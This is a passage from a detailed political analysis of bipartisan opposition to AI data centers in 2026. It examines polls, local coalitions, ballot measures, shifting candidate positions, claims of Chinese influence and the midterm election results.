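| Property rights | Right, but used on both sides of the dispute | A commissioner defends landowners' right to build | Reason |
| Censorship by tech companies | Right | A Republican senator's book, no poll of opponents | Hawley |
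| Christian objections to transhumanism | Right | A conservative commentator's book, no poll of opponents | Allen |
| Tax breaks | Both | Top concern for 21% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans | Global Strategy Group |
| Electricity bills | Both | Top concern for 39% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans | Global Strategy Group |
| Strain on the water supply | Both | Top concern for 29% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans | Global Strategy Group |
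| Noise | Both | Top concern for 16% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans | Global Strategy Group |
| Secret deals | Both | 34% of opposing Reddit posts concern secrecy or disputed approvals, party unknown | Koyama and colleagues |

The parties differ only slightly on most of the arguments, but widely on fossil fuels and on whether the economy is rigged. A campaign that focuses on bills, noise and secrecy should therefore be harder to portray as left-wing than one that focuses on emissions and billionaires, even if the same people run both.

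### Water as nature and water as supply

Republicans raise water almost as often as Democrats do, even though it would seem to be an environmental issue like carbon. When the University of Virginia asked opponents of data centers to explain their views, both parties used "water" and "power" far more than any other words, but Democrats used "environment" much more than Republicans did. The danger of AI itself was not among the most common themes.

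Word counts can mislead, since "power" might mean electricity or political influence, and "water" might mean rivers or tap water. The university's National Security Institute, which ran the survey, believes that national security depends on data centers, so it has an interest in learning how to overcome opposition to them. But that interest doesn't obviously explain why Republicans and Democrats would use the same words.

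Two of the statements on Global Strategy Group's list were about water. The parties differed by only 2 points in how often they chose the statement that data centers strain the local water supply, especially in drought-prone areas. The gap was wider for the statement that data centers pollute drinking water with dangerous chemicals, which 27 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans chose. This fits the idea that conservatives respond more to shortages than to pollution, though the samples are too small to be confident that the two gaps really differ.

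Conservative and left-leaning communities have both opposed data centers partly to protect water. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80 percent of the vote in 2024, conservative residents fought a 40,000-acre project partly because of its effects on the shrinking Great Salt Lake, Grist reports. In left-leaning Monterey Park, California, voters banned data centers to protect "air quality, drinking water resources, and public health". The Utah residents' concern went beyond their own water supply, but the lake was local, and they could object to losing it without taking a position on climate change.

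The partisan gap on water may also depend on whether a poll asks about AI in general or a local data center. Blue Rose asked how the rise of AI would affect the drinking water supply. The share expecting benefits minus the share expecting harm was −14 points among Harris voters and −5 among Trump voters. That 9-point gap is wider than the one on local water strain, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. A Republican may believe that a data center would drain a nearby aquifer but not that AI threatens the nation's water.

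Electricity use can likewise be an environmental concern or a financial one. For *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) asked 2,187 people for their greatest environmental concern about data centers. More than 45 percent chose electricity use and 27 percent chose water use. The question described electricity as an environmental concern, but some of the people who chose it were probably thinking about their bills.

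A direct test would randomly assign Republicans to read one of two descriptions of the same data center, using the same amount of water. One group would read that nearby wells could run dry, and the other that the withdrawals could damage a river ecosystem. If the first group were more opposed to the data center and less likely to call the campaign against it left-wing, the description would explain the difference, because the underlying facts were the same. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

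Environmental groups often combine the two kinds of argument. Food & Water Action, for example, calls data centers "water-sucking, bill-skyrocketing, dirty fossil fuel-spewing." The complaints about water and bills appeal to both parties, but the one about fossil fuels divides them, so a conservative who agrees with the first two may still see the campaign as left-wing.

Solving the water problem could also divide the alliance. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports that net support rose by 31 points when people learned that modern data centers recycle water. But closed-loop cooling, which saves water, may use more energy than evaporative cooling. If a developer switches to closed-loop cooling and burns more natural gas to run it, a rancher worried about wells may be satisfied, while a climate group has a new reason to object.

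## Local coalitions and local votes against data centers

A local campaign can avoid many of these disagreements because its members only have to agree on whether their town or county should allow a data center, not on climate policy or AI.

### Farmers and the Sierra Club in Nebraska

Cass County, between Omaha and Lincoln, gave Trump about two-thirds of its vote in 2024. Weissert and Bryan (2026), in *Polarized America united around one issue*, report that the energy company Tenaska may take options on more than 1,300 acres there. Activists fear this would lead to a data center with its own gas power plant. Tenaska says only that it is exploring whether it could generate power for large customers. Another company, CyrusOne, controls nearly 400 acres near Plattsmouth. Residents have organized even though neither company has announced a data center.

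At the meeting in Murdock, farmers and the Sierra Club shared worries about farmland, water, electricity bills and the power of large corporations over small towns. Weissert and Bryan do not list climate change among these shared concerns. The Sierra Club's attorney, Ken Winston, thought communities should be able to refuse data centers, but he expected them to "happen somewhere" and did not call for a national halt.

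Money divides the farmers more than party does. Judy Stroy, a fifth-generation farmer, worried about how much land the county was losing, but said an offer of $40,000 an acre would be hard to turn down. Local land usually sells for about $10,000 an acre, so the owners of 1,300 acres would together receive $39 million more at that price than from ordinary buyers.

In Murdock, the person who voiced concern about AI argued for construction. Mike Gage, who leads the state's federation of labor unions, said he was personally concerned that AI was replacing workers, but he wanted the jobs that data centers would bring.

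Cass County approved its 12-month moratorium in August 2026, after many other Nebraska counties had done the same (Ronen, 2026, *Cass County joins data center moratorium push*). Not all Republican areas of the state have done so. Kearney, in another county that Trump won easily, spent more than a decade trying to attract the industry and is about to get a campus of nearly 400 megawatts (Gentry, 2026, *Kearney poised to go all in on data centers*).

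### Conservative opponents in Utah and Florida

The project in Box Elder County, Utah, would cover 40,000 acres, roughly the land area of Washington, D.C. Its best-known backer is the celebrity investor Kevin O'Leary. Grist reports that the rural conservatives who oppose it are concerned about the Great Salt Lake and also object to the project's tax breaks on electricity and property. The dispute was still going on in June 2026.

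Nothing in Grist's account suggests that these conservatives joined forces with people on the left. In a county where Trump won nearly 80 percent of the vote, opponents can't win without conservatives and have little need for anyone else. The concern about the lake shows that a Republican majority can share a cause with environmentalists, but not that the two groups can work together.

Weisberger (2026), in *The newest bipartisan issue*, reports that Hernando County, Florida, where Trump also won about two-thirds of the vote, approved a one-year moratorium on applications for data centers, and that a group called No Data Centers Hernando County wants a permanent ban. The group's protest was part of a national campaign by Humans First. The campaign's complaints about water, electricity, noise, surveillance and weak local control closely resemble those of progressive groups. Weisberger also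 quotes The Verge, which found a more distinctively right-wing fear that China would infiltrate American technology.

Surveillance and Chinese infiltration, like censorship, are worries about the technology rather than the building, so conservatives can bring concerns about AI into a local campaign without help from environmentalists. Florida law may also have made local action easier. It preserves local governments' authority to reject data centers, so conservatives can demand a ban in the name of local control.

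### Two Democratic-leaning places

Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers in June 2026. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, Measure NDC amends the land-use section of the city's plan to prohibit them. City officials put the measure on the ballot, so opponents of data centers did not have to collect signatures. The city is in Los Angeles County, where Kamala Harris won nearly two-thirds of the vote in 2024.

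The ban has an environmental purpose, but it applies to every data center, including one that runs on solar power, and it doesn't regulate AI models. Voters in conservative Piqua, Ohio, adopted much the same policy five months later.

The opposition is more mixed in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, which Harris also won. Oracle plans a $165 billion complex there, Project Jupiter, in a state whose largest reservoir has fallen to 1.3 percent of capacity. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water attorney whose family grows pecans, ran for the county commission as a Republican partly because of the project. She told Weissert and Bryan that the dispute was "not about blue vs. red". The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, asked the state's Supreme Court to stop the developers from using a new well for construction.

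The court agreed in August to halt use of the well until the case ends, but this did not stop the project. In response to complaints about water, Oracle has promised $50 million for local water and wastewater systems and says its closed-loop cooling will use little water.

Of these places, Cass County is the clearest case of conservatives and environmentalists meeting and making a demand together. In Box Elder, Hernando and Monterey Park, the local majority made demands that people in the other party were making elsewhere. Journalists often call both patterns bipartisan, but only the first requires people to cooperate with their political opponents.

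### How many groups, and how many projects stopped

Grist counts more than 800 groups opposing about 1,500 planned data centers and describes their opposition as a series of distinct fights. People in the same town may oppose a data center because of light pollution, greenhouse gases or existential fears about AI. Opponents stalled or blocked 75 projects in the first three months of 2026, equivalent to about 5 percent of the contested ones.

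The value of the affected projects has grown quickly. Data Center Watch counted $64 billion in projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, or about $6 billion a month. The figure for early 2026 was $130 billion in three months, or about $43 billion a month. But projects have also become much larger. Project Jupiter alone would cost more than all 75 of those projects together, so one delay can greatly change the total. A stalled project may also go ahead later.

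Local governments have imposed many more limits on data centers than voters have. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before its residents voted on 21 measures in November, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). Only six local measures had gone to voters nationwide before then, so local officials must have adopted nearly all of these moratoriums.

### The measures of November 3, 2026

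In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, apparently became the first American city to hold a vote over data centers, according to Katzenberger (2026), *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum*. Residents voted 66 to 34 percent to require voter approval before the city creates large tax-incentive districts. Trump had won the surrounding county, and he backed the data center under construction in the city.

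Seven months later, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favored limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centers, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centers. With the six earlier votes included, opponents of data centers won 46 of 47 votes that year, which matches the Humans First tally in Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026).

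The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). They may have wanted a data center, or they may have thought the reviews would also burden other businesses.

Some of the Ohio results were lopsided. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* reports that about 80 percent of voters in Wilmington rejected the rezoning of four parcels for data centers. In the village of Perry, more than 87 percent voted to require financial guarantees from developers who accept tax incentives. Ali (2026) reports in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* that voters in Piqua banned data centers by two to one and recalled three city commissioners. The three, including the mayor and vice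 mayor, had approved a data center for Meta a year earlier.

Voters in Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people, banned data centers less than six months after a company proposed a gas plant to power one. One opponent was Angela Huffman, a sixth-generation farmer who runs Farm Action, a national group that campaigns against corporate concentration in agriculture. The group's argument about corporate power could appeal to a progressive, but Huffman can make it to neighbors as a farmer who lives about 10 miles from the site.

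### Did Republican places vote differently?

Trump won six of the 10 states with measures: Florida, Kansas, Nevada, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. Limits on data centers won 27 of the 28 votes in those states and all 13 in the states that Harris won. Only one of the 27 wins in Trump's states, in Ohio, was advisory rather than binding, compared with eight of the 13 in Harris's states. This difference probably reflects state rules about ballot measures more than how strongly people felt.

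State results say little about a particular town, so the table sorts 22 of the measures by how the surrounding county voted for president.

| County's 2024 vote | Places with measures | Wins for limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trump above 70% | Wilmington (four measures), Adams County (two), Ashville, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | 10 of 10 |
| Trump 55–70% | Conneaut, Defiance, Granville, Hubbard, Perry and Trenton, Ohio | 6 of 6 |
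| Trump below 55%, but ahead of Harris | Sunbury, Ohio; Harwood, North Dakota | 1 of 2 |
| Harris ahead | Grove City and Oregon, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin; Boulder City, Nevada | 4 of 4 |

A town can vote differently from its county. Boulder City, for example, is much more Republican than Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. But the results in the most Republican counties are too consistent for this to matter much.

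Some of these wins had margins too large to reach without Trump voters. Suppose Trump voters made up 75 percent of the people who voted in Wilmington, roughly their share in the county in 2024. Even if the other 25 percent all rejected the rezoning, 55 of the 80 percentage points against it must have come from Trump voters, which means at least 73 percent of them rejected it.

Turnout could weaken this conclusion, because 2026 was a good year for Democrats and some Trump voters may have stayed home. If Trump voters were only 60 percent of Wilmington's electorate, the minimum falls to 67 percent, still a large majority. In Piqua, the minimum is 52 percent if Trump voters were 70 percent of the electorate, but 44 percent if they were 60 percent. The true figures are probably higher in both places, since some Harris voters must have supported data centers.

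However, wins and losses can't show whether the parties are moving apart, because opponents could win in both Republican and Democratic towns whether the gap between the parties is narrow or wide. If people voted as they answered Gallup's March poll, opponents would get about 67 percent of the vote in a town that is 70 percent Republican and 30 percent Democratic, and 71 percent in a town with the opposite mix. If they voted as they answered the University of Massachusetts poll, which found a wider gap between the parties, opponents would get 59 and 69 percent.

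If Democratic opposition stayed at the 76 percent found in the Massachusetts poll, Republican opposition would have to fall below about 39 percent before opponents lost the vote in the Republican town. The partisan gap would then be around 37 points, slightly wider than the 2008 gap on whether global warming had begun. Opponents could therefore keep winning in Republican areas for years after the issue had started to divide the parties.

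### How a measure reaches the ballot

Most towns never vote on data centers, and the ones that do are not typical. Opponents of the Wilmington rezoning needed 1,122 signatures to force a vote, or 35 percent of the turnout in the last election for governor. They submitted 1,529 unverified signatures, according to Ballotpedia. With that much support before the campaign began, a big win was likely.

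Some campaigns ended before a vote because they had less support. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents submitted about 2,800 of the about 5,000 signatures they needed. Others never reached a vote for legal reasons. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data center, and the council in Mason, Michigan, repealed a disputed ordinance, which left voters nothing to decide. Places like Kearney, where the city wanted a data center, are missing from the list of measures.

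Selection doesn't explain every result, though. In Boulder City, officials themselves asked voters to allow data centers in one area, and voters refused. Petition rules probably favor strong campaigns in both Republican and Democratic towns, so they distort the comparison between the two less than they distort the overall record of 40 wins in 41 votes. A more serious limitation is that more than half of the measures were in Ohio. Wilmington voters also decided four of the measures on the same day, so those four are closer to one result than to four.

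Many of the measures were also narrow. Those in Wilmington, Boulder City, Janesville and Ashville concerned particular sites or one company's plans. Janesville's voters kept the right to approve a large project later, and Perry's measure allows data centers whose developers provide the guarantee. None of the measures would require a company to test an AI model or limit what it can do. A resident could vote for any of them and still want the United States to build data centers elsewhere, and to build them faster than China.

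### Keeping national politics out of the room

The coalitions may hold together because these questions are narrow. A county board doesn't set national climate policy, and people can oppose its decisions without criticizing the president. Brian Ingram, a Trump voter in Oklahoma whose lawn sign read "Jesus Was Born on Ag Land", told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Trump and the state's Republican governor wanted data centers, "but these things don't affect these people". He could disagree with both leaders about one project without deciding that they were wrong about anything else. In rural Hanover County, Virginia, where hundreds of people have protested, one resident told Michigan Public (2026) that the issue was the first in a long time to unite Republicans and Democrats.

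Activists with national goals already attend these meetings. According to the Inquirer, the Democratic Socialists of America helped bring hundreds of residents to hearings in Arizona, Indiana and Maryland. If a socialist group can help fill a hearing in Indiana, an AI safety group probably could too. Asking the other people there to support a national ban on superintelligence would be riskier, because they would have to take sides on a question they could ignore in the local dispute.

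Ohio is a partial test of what happens when a local campaign grows. Volunteers led by residents of Brown and Adams counties, both rural and overwhelmingly Republican, proposed a constitutional amendment to ban large data centers statewide. WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026) reports that they had about three months to collect more than 413,000 valid signatures from at least half of the state's 88 counties. They had recorded 76,626 when they gave up on the 2026 ballot, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026).

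This failure reflects the difficulty of collecting signatures more than it reflects public opinion. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building data centers. Nine communities also passed local versions of the amendment in November. The organizers now hope to put the amendment on the ballot in 2027, but November's record turnout has made that harder because the required number of signatures depends on how many people voted for governor (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*).

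If the amendment reaches the ballot, it will probably attract much more industry advertising and attention from party leaders than Piqua's ban did. Researchers could then compare the two votes in the same towns. If Piqua's support for a statewide ban fell well below two-thirds while support in Democratic towns held steady, that would suggest that local agreement does not last through a larger campaign.

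## National politicians and the 2026 midterm elections

Voters turned against data centers largely before politicians did, whereas in the standard account of how an issue becomes partisan, party leaders take opposing sides first and voters follow. Less than a year before the midterms, state leaders of both parties were still offering companies incentives to build data centers, as Elliott recalls in *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (2026). After voters turned against them, many politicians in both parties did too, but President Trump did not.

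### Early Republican critics

In May 2025 almost every House Republican voted for a version of Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states and localities for ten years from regulating AI models or the data centers that run them. *Big Tech Crashes Headlong Into American Democracy* (Cooper, 2026) lists only five Republicans who did not vote for the bill, including Thomas Massie of Kentucky. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for it but said two weeks later that she had not known about the AI provision and would otherwise have voted no. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, campaigned against the provision on his program *War Room*. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

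These critics were not yet campaigning against data centers. Greene objected to the federal government overriding the states, and Massie was mainly worried about the federal debt. Massie later lost his primary to a challenger loyal to Trump, but he had quarreled with Trump over many other issues, so his defeat is weak evidence of the political risk of opposing the AI industry.

Democrats were quicker to see that the issue could win votes. In November 2025 they won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey and two seats on the Georgia commission that regulates electricity companies. In *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, Goldman (2025) argues that data centers contributed. A column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, warned that Republicans could lose the midterms over data centers because "the political right barely whispers about" the issue. The columnist thought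 this silence was absurd, since Republicans had complained about land seizures, surveillance and the power of technology companies during the Biden years.

### What the Sanders bill demands

In March 2026, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop construction of new data centers until Congress enacts federal protections for workers, consumers and the environment. County moratoriums usually end after a year or so, but this one would have no fixed end date. A Republican who only wanted to stop a project in her district would have to accept a bill that makes new construction depend on labor and environmental laws she probably opposes.

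The New Republic objected that this framing could split a coalition that already included Republicans. In Michigan, a Republican state representative had led a bipartisan effort for a moratorium. In Florida, Ron DeSantis had proposed letting communities limit construction, and James Fishback, a Republican candidate for governor, complained that companies were building in farming communities rather than next door to Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate.

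The bill did not unite Democrats either. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, like Trump's interior secretary, Doug Burgum, argued that a moratorium would give China the lead in AI. Construction unions, whose support Democrats usually want, have members working on a huge number of data centers and are struggling to recruit enough apprentices, according to PBS. Reid (2026), in *Democrats can take the lead on one of the nation’s top issues*, urged fellow Democrats to reject moratoriums because they threaten those jobs and the tax revenue that pays for public services.

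Later events only partly support The New Republic's objection. Five months after Sanders introduced the bill, Republican candidates in Michigan and Pennsylvania called for moratoriums of their own, so his sponsorship had not kept all Republicans from supporting the idea. But they wanted temporary pauses, without the bill's national labor and environmental conditions. Republicans can evidently call for a moratorium without adopting Sanders's reasons for it. That suits people who only want to stop a data center, but it is less useful to AI safety groups, because Republicans can also leave out the warnings about catastrophe.

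### Democratic governors hesitate

Maine's legislature was the first in the country to pass a moratorium on data centers, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. By then legislators had introduced similar measures in at least 13 other states, according to RSN's *Opposition to Data Centers*. New York's legislature also passed a moratorium, which Governor Kathy Hochul, another Democrat, did not immediately sign.

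Another column in The Blaze attacked both governors from the right. It argued that corporate money puts more pressure on politicians as they rise to higher office, and it praised small places that had acted on their own, such as Coffee County, Tennessee, which Trump won by 55 points and which had passed an 18-month moratorium. It also described left-wing environmentalists as naturally opposed to growth, so its writer saw them as unlikely allies rather than as the group the cause belonged to. At that point a conservative could still plausibly accuse Democrats of being too friendly to data centers.

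Hochul then imposed a one-year moratorium by executive order, making New York the first state with one. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reports that Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who had wanted a three-year moratorium, is touring the state, including Republican areas, to press Hochul to sign a bill that would go further. A White House official said that Hochul should embrace Trump's energy agenda if she was serious about lowering costs, and that "Democrats want to stifle innovation and weaken America's competitive edge over China". The official blamed the whole party, although Hochul had acted alone and another Democratic governor had just vetoed the same policy. In Zaller's model, this kind of party cue should matter most, because Republicans can learn from it which side their party is on.

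### Republican candidates change their minds

The largest shift among Republicans came in August 2026. In Texas, Greg Abbott, who had called for regulation in June, announced a pause on new data centers. According to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026), he also wanted to restrict them in rural communities and end their tax incentives, after his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the state the "wild west of data centers". The table, based mostly on Elliott's account, shows how far Abbott and four other politicians moved.

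| Politician | Earlier position | Position by late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Abbott, Republican governor of Texas | Called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025 | Announced a pause on new data centers |
| Mike Rogers, Republican candidate for senator in Michigan | Supported building them | Called for a one-year moratorium |
| Byron Donalds, Republican candidate for governor of Florida | Mocked opponents and ruled out bans | Spent over $2 million on an ad promising to "protect" the state from data centers |
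| Stacy Garrity, Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania | Said the state should welcome more of them | Backed a temporary moratorium |
| Josh Shapiro, Democratic governor of Pennsylvania | Promoted an Amazon project as the largest investment in state history | Revoked fast-track approval and imposed new rules |

In Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the Republican candidates for governor attacked their Democratic opponents as too friendly to the industry. In Pennsylvania, Garrity ran ads against Shapiro for welcoming "data centers in our backyards", though she had recently wanted to welcome them too. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany nicknamed his opponent "Data Center David Crowley" and campaigned against the state's tax incentives. Crowley answered that not all data centers are alike.

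The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, went further than most politicians by addressing the technology as well as the data centers. His plan would block data centers that could use Chinese technology and hold data centers responsible if AI systems harm children. The second measure concerns what AI systems do, though neither is about loss of control over AI.

Some of these politicians clearly changed their position because they feared losing. Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, had courted the industry as lieutenant governor and, as Brookings (2026) describes, encouraged towns to build data centers. In an August 18 memo, the campaign organization for Senate Republicans called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The organization also privately warned AI companies that if Husted lost, support for data centers could weaken across the country.

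### Trump stays on the other side

Trump defended data centers. In a July 15 post, quoted in McDowell News' *Data center politics*, he promised that income from data centers would go to "red States, and some blue". In August he told an interviewer that communities that refuse data centers are "making a mistake". On August 31 he posted that the only reason for a community not to want them was "if they want to end up being backwards and poor", as Lumetta reports in *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*.

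House Republicans in close races found this unhelpful. *Republicans struggle for footing on data center response ahead of midterms* (Davidson and Brugger, 2026) describes first-term members pressing Speaker Mike Johnson for a bill while party leaders remained undecided. Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania said communities were "begging us for help". Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House energy committee, hoped to satisfy both groups with a bill on data centers' effects on the electrical grid, which he said was in line with Trump's position.

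Pinedo's *Presidential flip?* (2026) reports that Amy Kremer, chair of Humans First, predicted in September that Trump would change his mind once he heard from voters on the campaign trail. Instead, he proposed his "dividend" for communities in October. This was at least an admission that people needed persuading, but Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that the idea seems to have backfired.

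Elliott points out that Trump's stance made it harder for other Republicans to convince voters that they would resist the industry. A Republican candidate can announce a moratorium in August, but voters have heard the party's leader call places that adopt one backward. Trump's stance could therefore push the issue toward the Democrats even if most Republican candidates take the popular side.

### The claim that China is behind it

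Some of the industry's defenders say the opposition isn't genuine. In May 2026 Burgum told an audience that it was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. That month the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes cryptocurrency, published a report claiming that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists with Chinese backing were working together to stop data centers. Guthrie asked the FBI and two White House technology advisers for a briefing on Chinese influence, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked the Justice Department to investigate.

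Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind the project in Box Elder County, Utah, made the most specific accusation. He said his staff had studied internet addresses and found "two cells" working for the Chinese government in the state: a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates, and Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit that has filed a lawsuit on behalf of five county residents. Both denied it. The nonprofit reported revenue of about $200,000 in its 2024 tax documents, roughly what it had raised every year for a decade, which is hard to reconcile with millions of dollars from Beijing. O'Leary later agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the Republican-controlled Utah Senate raised concerns.

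A Chinese influence operation did exist, but it was small. In June OpenAI said it had banned a cluster of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company for provincial governments, that had used ChatGPT to write posts and make images about data centers and electricity costs. The operators had posed as Americans. OpenAI found that the posts attracted little attention and that the debate predated them. OpenAI depends on data centers and would benefit from discrediting their opponents, so this finding is more believable than a claim of wide influence would have been.

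Researchers outside the industry reached similar conclusions. Graphika, a social media analysis company that had followed the subject on several platforms for a year, told WIRED in *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that Americans were leading the online discussion. It had found a network of AI-generated personas that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and some Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may have posted images of data centers just to earn money. Darren Linvill, who helps run a center at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, said, "We haven't found much." He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but he saw no need for them when so many real people were already angry. He added that Chinese state media seemed much more interested in promoting China's own data centers.

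The claim about a left-wing network is partly true, in that the Democratic Socialists of America and Food and Water Watch openly campaign against data centers. Their supporters may fill some seats at a hearing, but their campaigns can't explain why most Trump voters in Wilmington, Ohio, voted against rezoning land for data centers.

If Republican senators and cabinet members keep telling Republicans that opposition to data centers is foreign or left-wing, some of them may come to distrust it, whether or not the claim is true. So far the accusation seems to have had little effect on opinion, since opposition kept rising through the autumn. But AI safety groups are more exposed to it than local residents are. If a group with wealthy donors in another state joins a county campaign, accusers can point to a real outside funder. Even Humans First, which is conservative, already faces claims that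 it is astroturf, a campaign that poses as a grassroots movement but is funded and directed by others. People familiar with the administration told Axios that the group has no influence in the White House.

### Democrats win in Texas, Ohio and Georgia

On November 3 Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states with many data centers, after long periods of Republican control. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) says all three winners had taken hard-line positions against data centers, and Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, reports that all three had promised moratoriums. Sherrod Brown defeated Husted in Ohio and returned to the Senate, and Abdul El-Sayed defeated Rogers in Michigan. Maine elected Hannah Pingree, a Democrat who has called for the kind of pause that Mills had vetoed.

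In one of election night's biggest surprises, Annie Andrews, a Democrat, unseated South Carolina Senator Darlene Graham after running ads that called her "Data Center Darline". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) says the ads portrayed Graham as Trump's puppet, more interested in promoting his data center than in lowering the cost of living. Andrews was asking voters to oppose data centers and Trump together, which a complaint about a dry well does not do.

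It is harder to say how many votes the issue changed. Writing for the progressive group More Perfect Union, Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) note in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* that supporters of moratoriums won at every level of government. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so supporters of nearly any Democratic policy could say the same. Ruddock (2026), who is sympathetic to data center opponents, warns in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that statewide and national races rarely depend on one issue, and lists grocery prices, corruption and immigration raids among voters' other concerns.

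In Texas, Hinojosa called on Abbott in July to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet, and Abbott announced a pause in August. A Texan who cared only about stopping construction therefore had two candidates to choose from, and the same was true in Michigan once Rogers changed his position. Perhaps voters didn't believe the candidates who switched, or perhaps most of them voted on other issues.

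Newsweek's evidence is weaker than its headline. It had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. That means little unless we know how common boosters were among all House Republicans. If three-quarters were boosters, a random group of 15 would include 13 or more of them about 24 percent of the time. Bresnahan, who had asked Congress to act on data centers, was one of the 13.

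The University of Massachusetts researchers behind the August survey write in Talking Points Memo that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, argues the same about one New Jersey district that a Democrat unexpectedly won. *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026), from Heatmap, a news site that covers data center fights closely, concludes that the issue probably did not flip many votes. The CBS finding that most Republican voters opposed a local data center but stayed with their party supports that conclusion.

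Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars to help the industry's preferred candidates in races from South Carolina to Arizona but had little success, according to Ruddock.

### The Humans First analysis of 1,540 counties

Humans First tried to measure how much data centers hurt Republicans in elections. Its analysis, which Fox News obtained, compares election results in 1,540 counties in 16 states. Counties with large data centers moved 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same state. The pattern appeared in 14 of the 16 states and in 25 of the 27 races for governor and senator. Among counties that Trump won by at least 20 points in 2024, the difference was 2.1 points.

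*Voters Reject Data Centers At The Ballot Box* (Scott, 2026) gives a slightly different figure for deep-red counties, 2.2 rather than 2.1. More importantly, it reports that the gap in deep-red counties with large data centers was only 0.75 points after the analysis controlled for other differences between counties.

| Counties with large data centers or projects | Extra movement toward Democrats (points) | After controls? |
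|---|---|---|
| All counties with large data centers | 2.2 | No |
| Deep-red, with large data centers | 2.1 | No |
| Deep-red, with large data centers | 0.75 | Yes |
| Deep-red, with projects only proposed | 1.1 | Yes |
| Nine deep-red counties on the Humans First bus tour | 2.2 | Yes |

Controlling for past voting, population, race and whether a county is rural removed almost two-thirds of the original gap. This makes sense because companies often want land near a city, with good power lines and fiber connections, and such counties may have moved toward Democrats in 2026 for reasons unrelated to data centers. The controls can't account for all of those reasons, so even the remaining 0.75 points may be partly due to something else.

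The effect on turnout appears similarly small. Republican vote totals fell by an extra 1.1 percent in deep-red counties with large data centers, while Democratic totals did not change significantly. In a county that would otherwise have had 14,000 Republican votes and 6,000 Democratic ones, a 1.1 percent drop would mean 154 fewer Republican votes and reduce the Republican lead from 40 points to about 39.5. If those 154 people had all voted for the Democrat instead, the Democratic total would have risen by 2.6 percent.

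The numbers therefore fit Republicans staying home slightly better than Republicans switching sides. The memo acknowledges that county totals can't settle this, and that the pattern is an association, not proof that data centers caused it. The distinction matters for whether the issue becomes partisan, because someone who is too annoyed to vote for a Republican but won't vote for a Democrat has not accepted that opposing data centers is a Democratic cause.

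The bus tour result deserves the least weight. Humans First made 35 stops in 27 states in September, nine of them in deep-red counties with a large project. Those nine counties moved 2.2 points further toward Democrats after controls, and had shown no comparable gap between 2020 and 2024. But the group chose the stops and may well have gone where people were already angriest. With only nine counties, one or two unusual results could also change the average.

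Humans First also has an interest in the outcome. It campaigns against what it calls backroom deals and wants Republicans to give communities the final say, so it benefits if Republicans believe that data centers lose them votes. Its position is narrower than Sanders's, since Humans First's *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked* calls the group "pro-innovation" and rejects a national moratorium. The group's interest is no reason to dismiss the analysis, especially as the memo includes the less dramatic figures. But an effect of 0.75 points would rarely decide an election. If deep-red counties with large data centers cast a tenth of a state's votes, the effect would change the statewide result by less than a tenth of a point.

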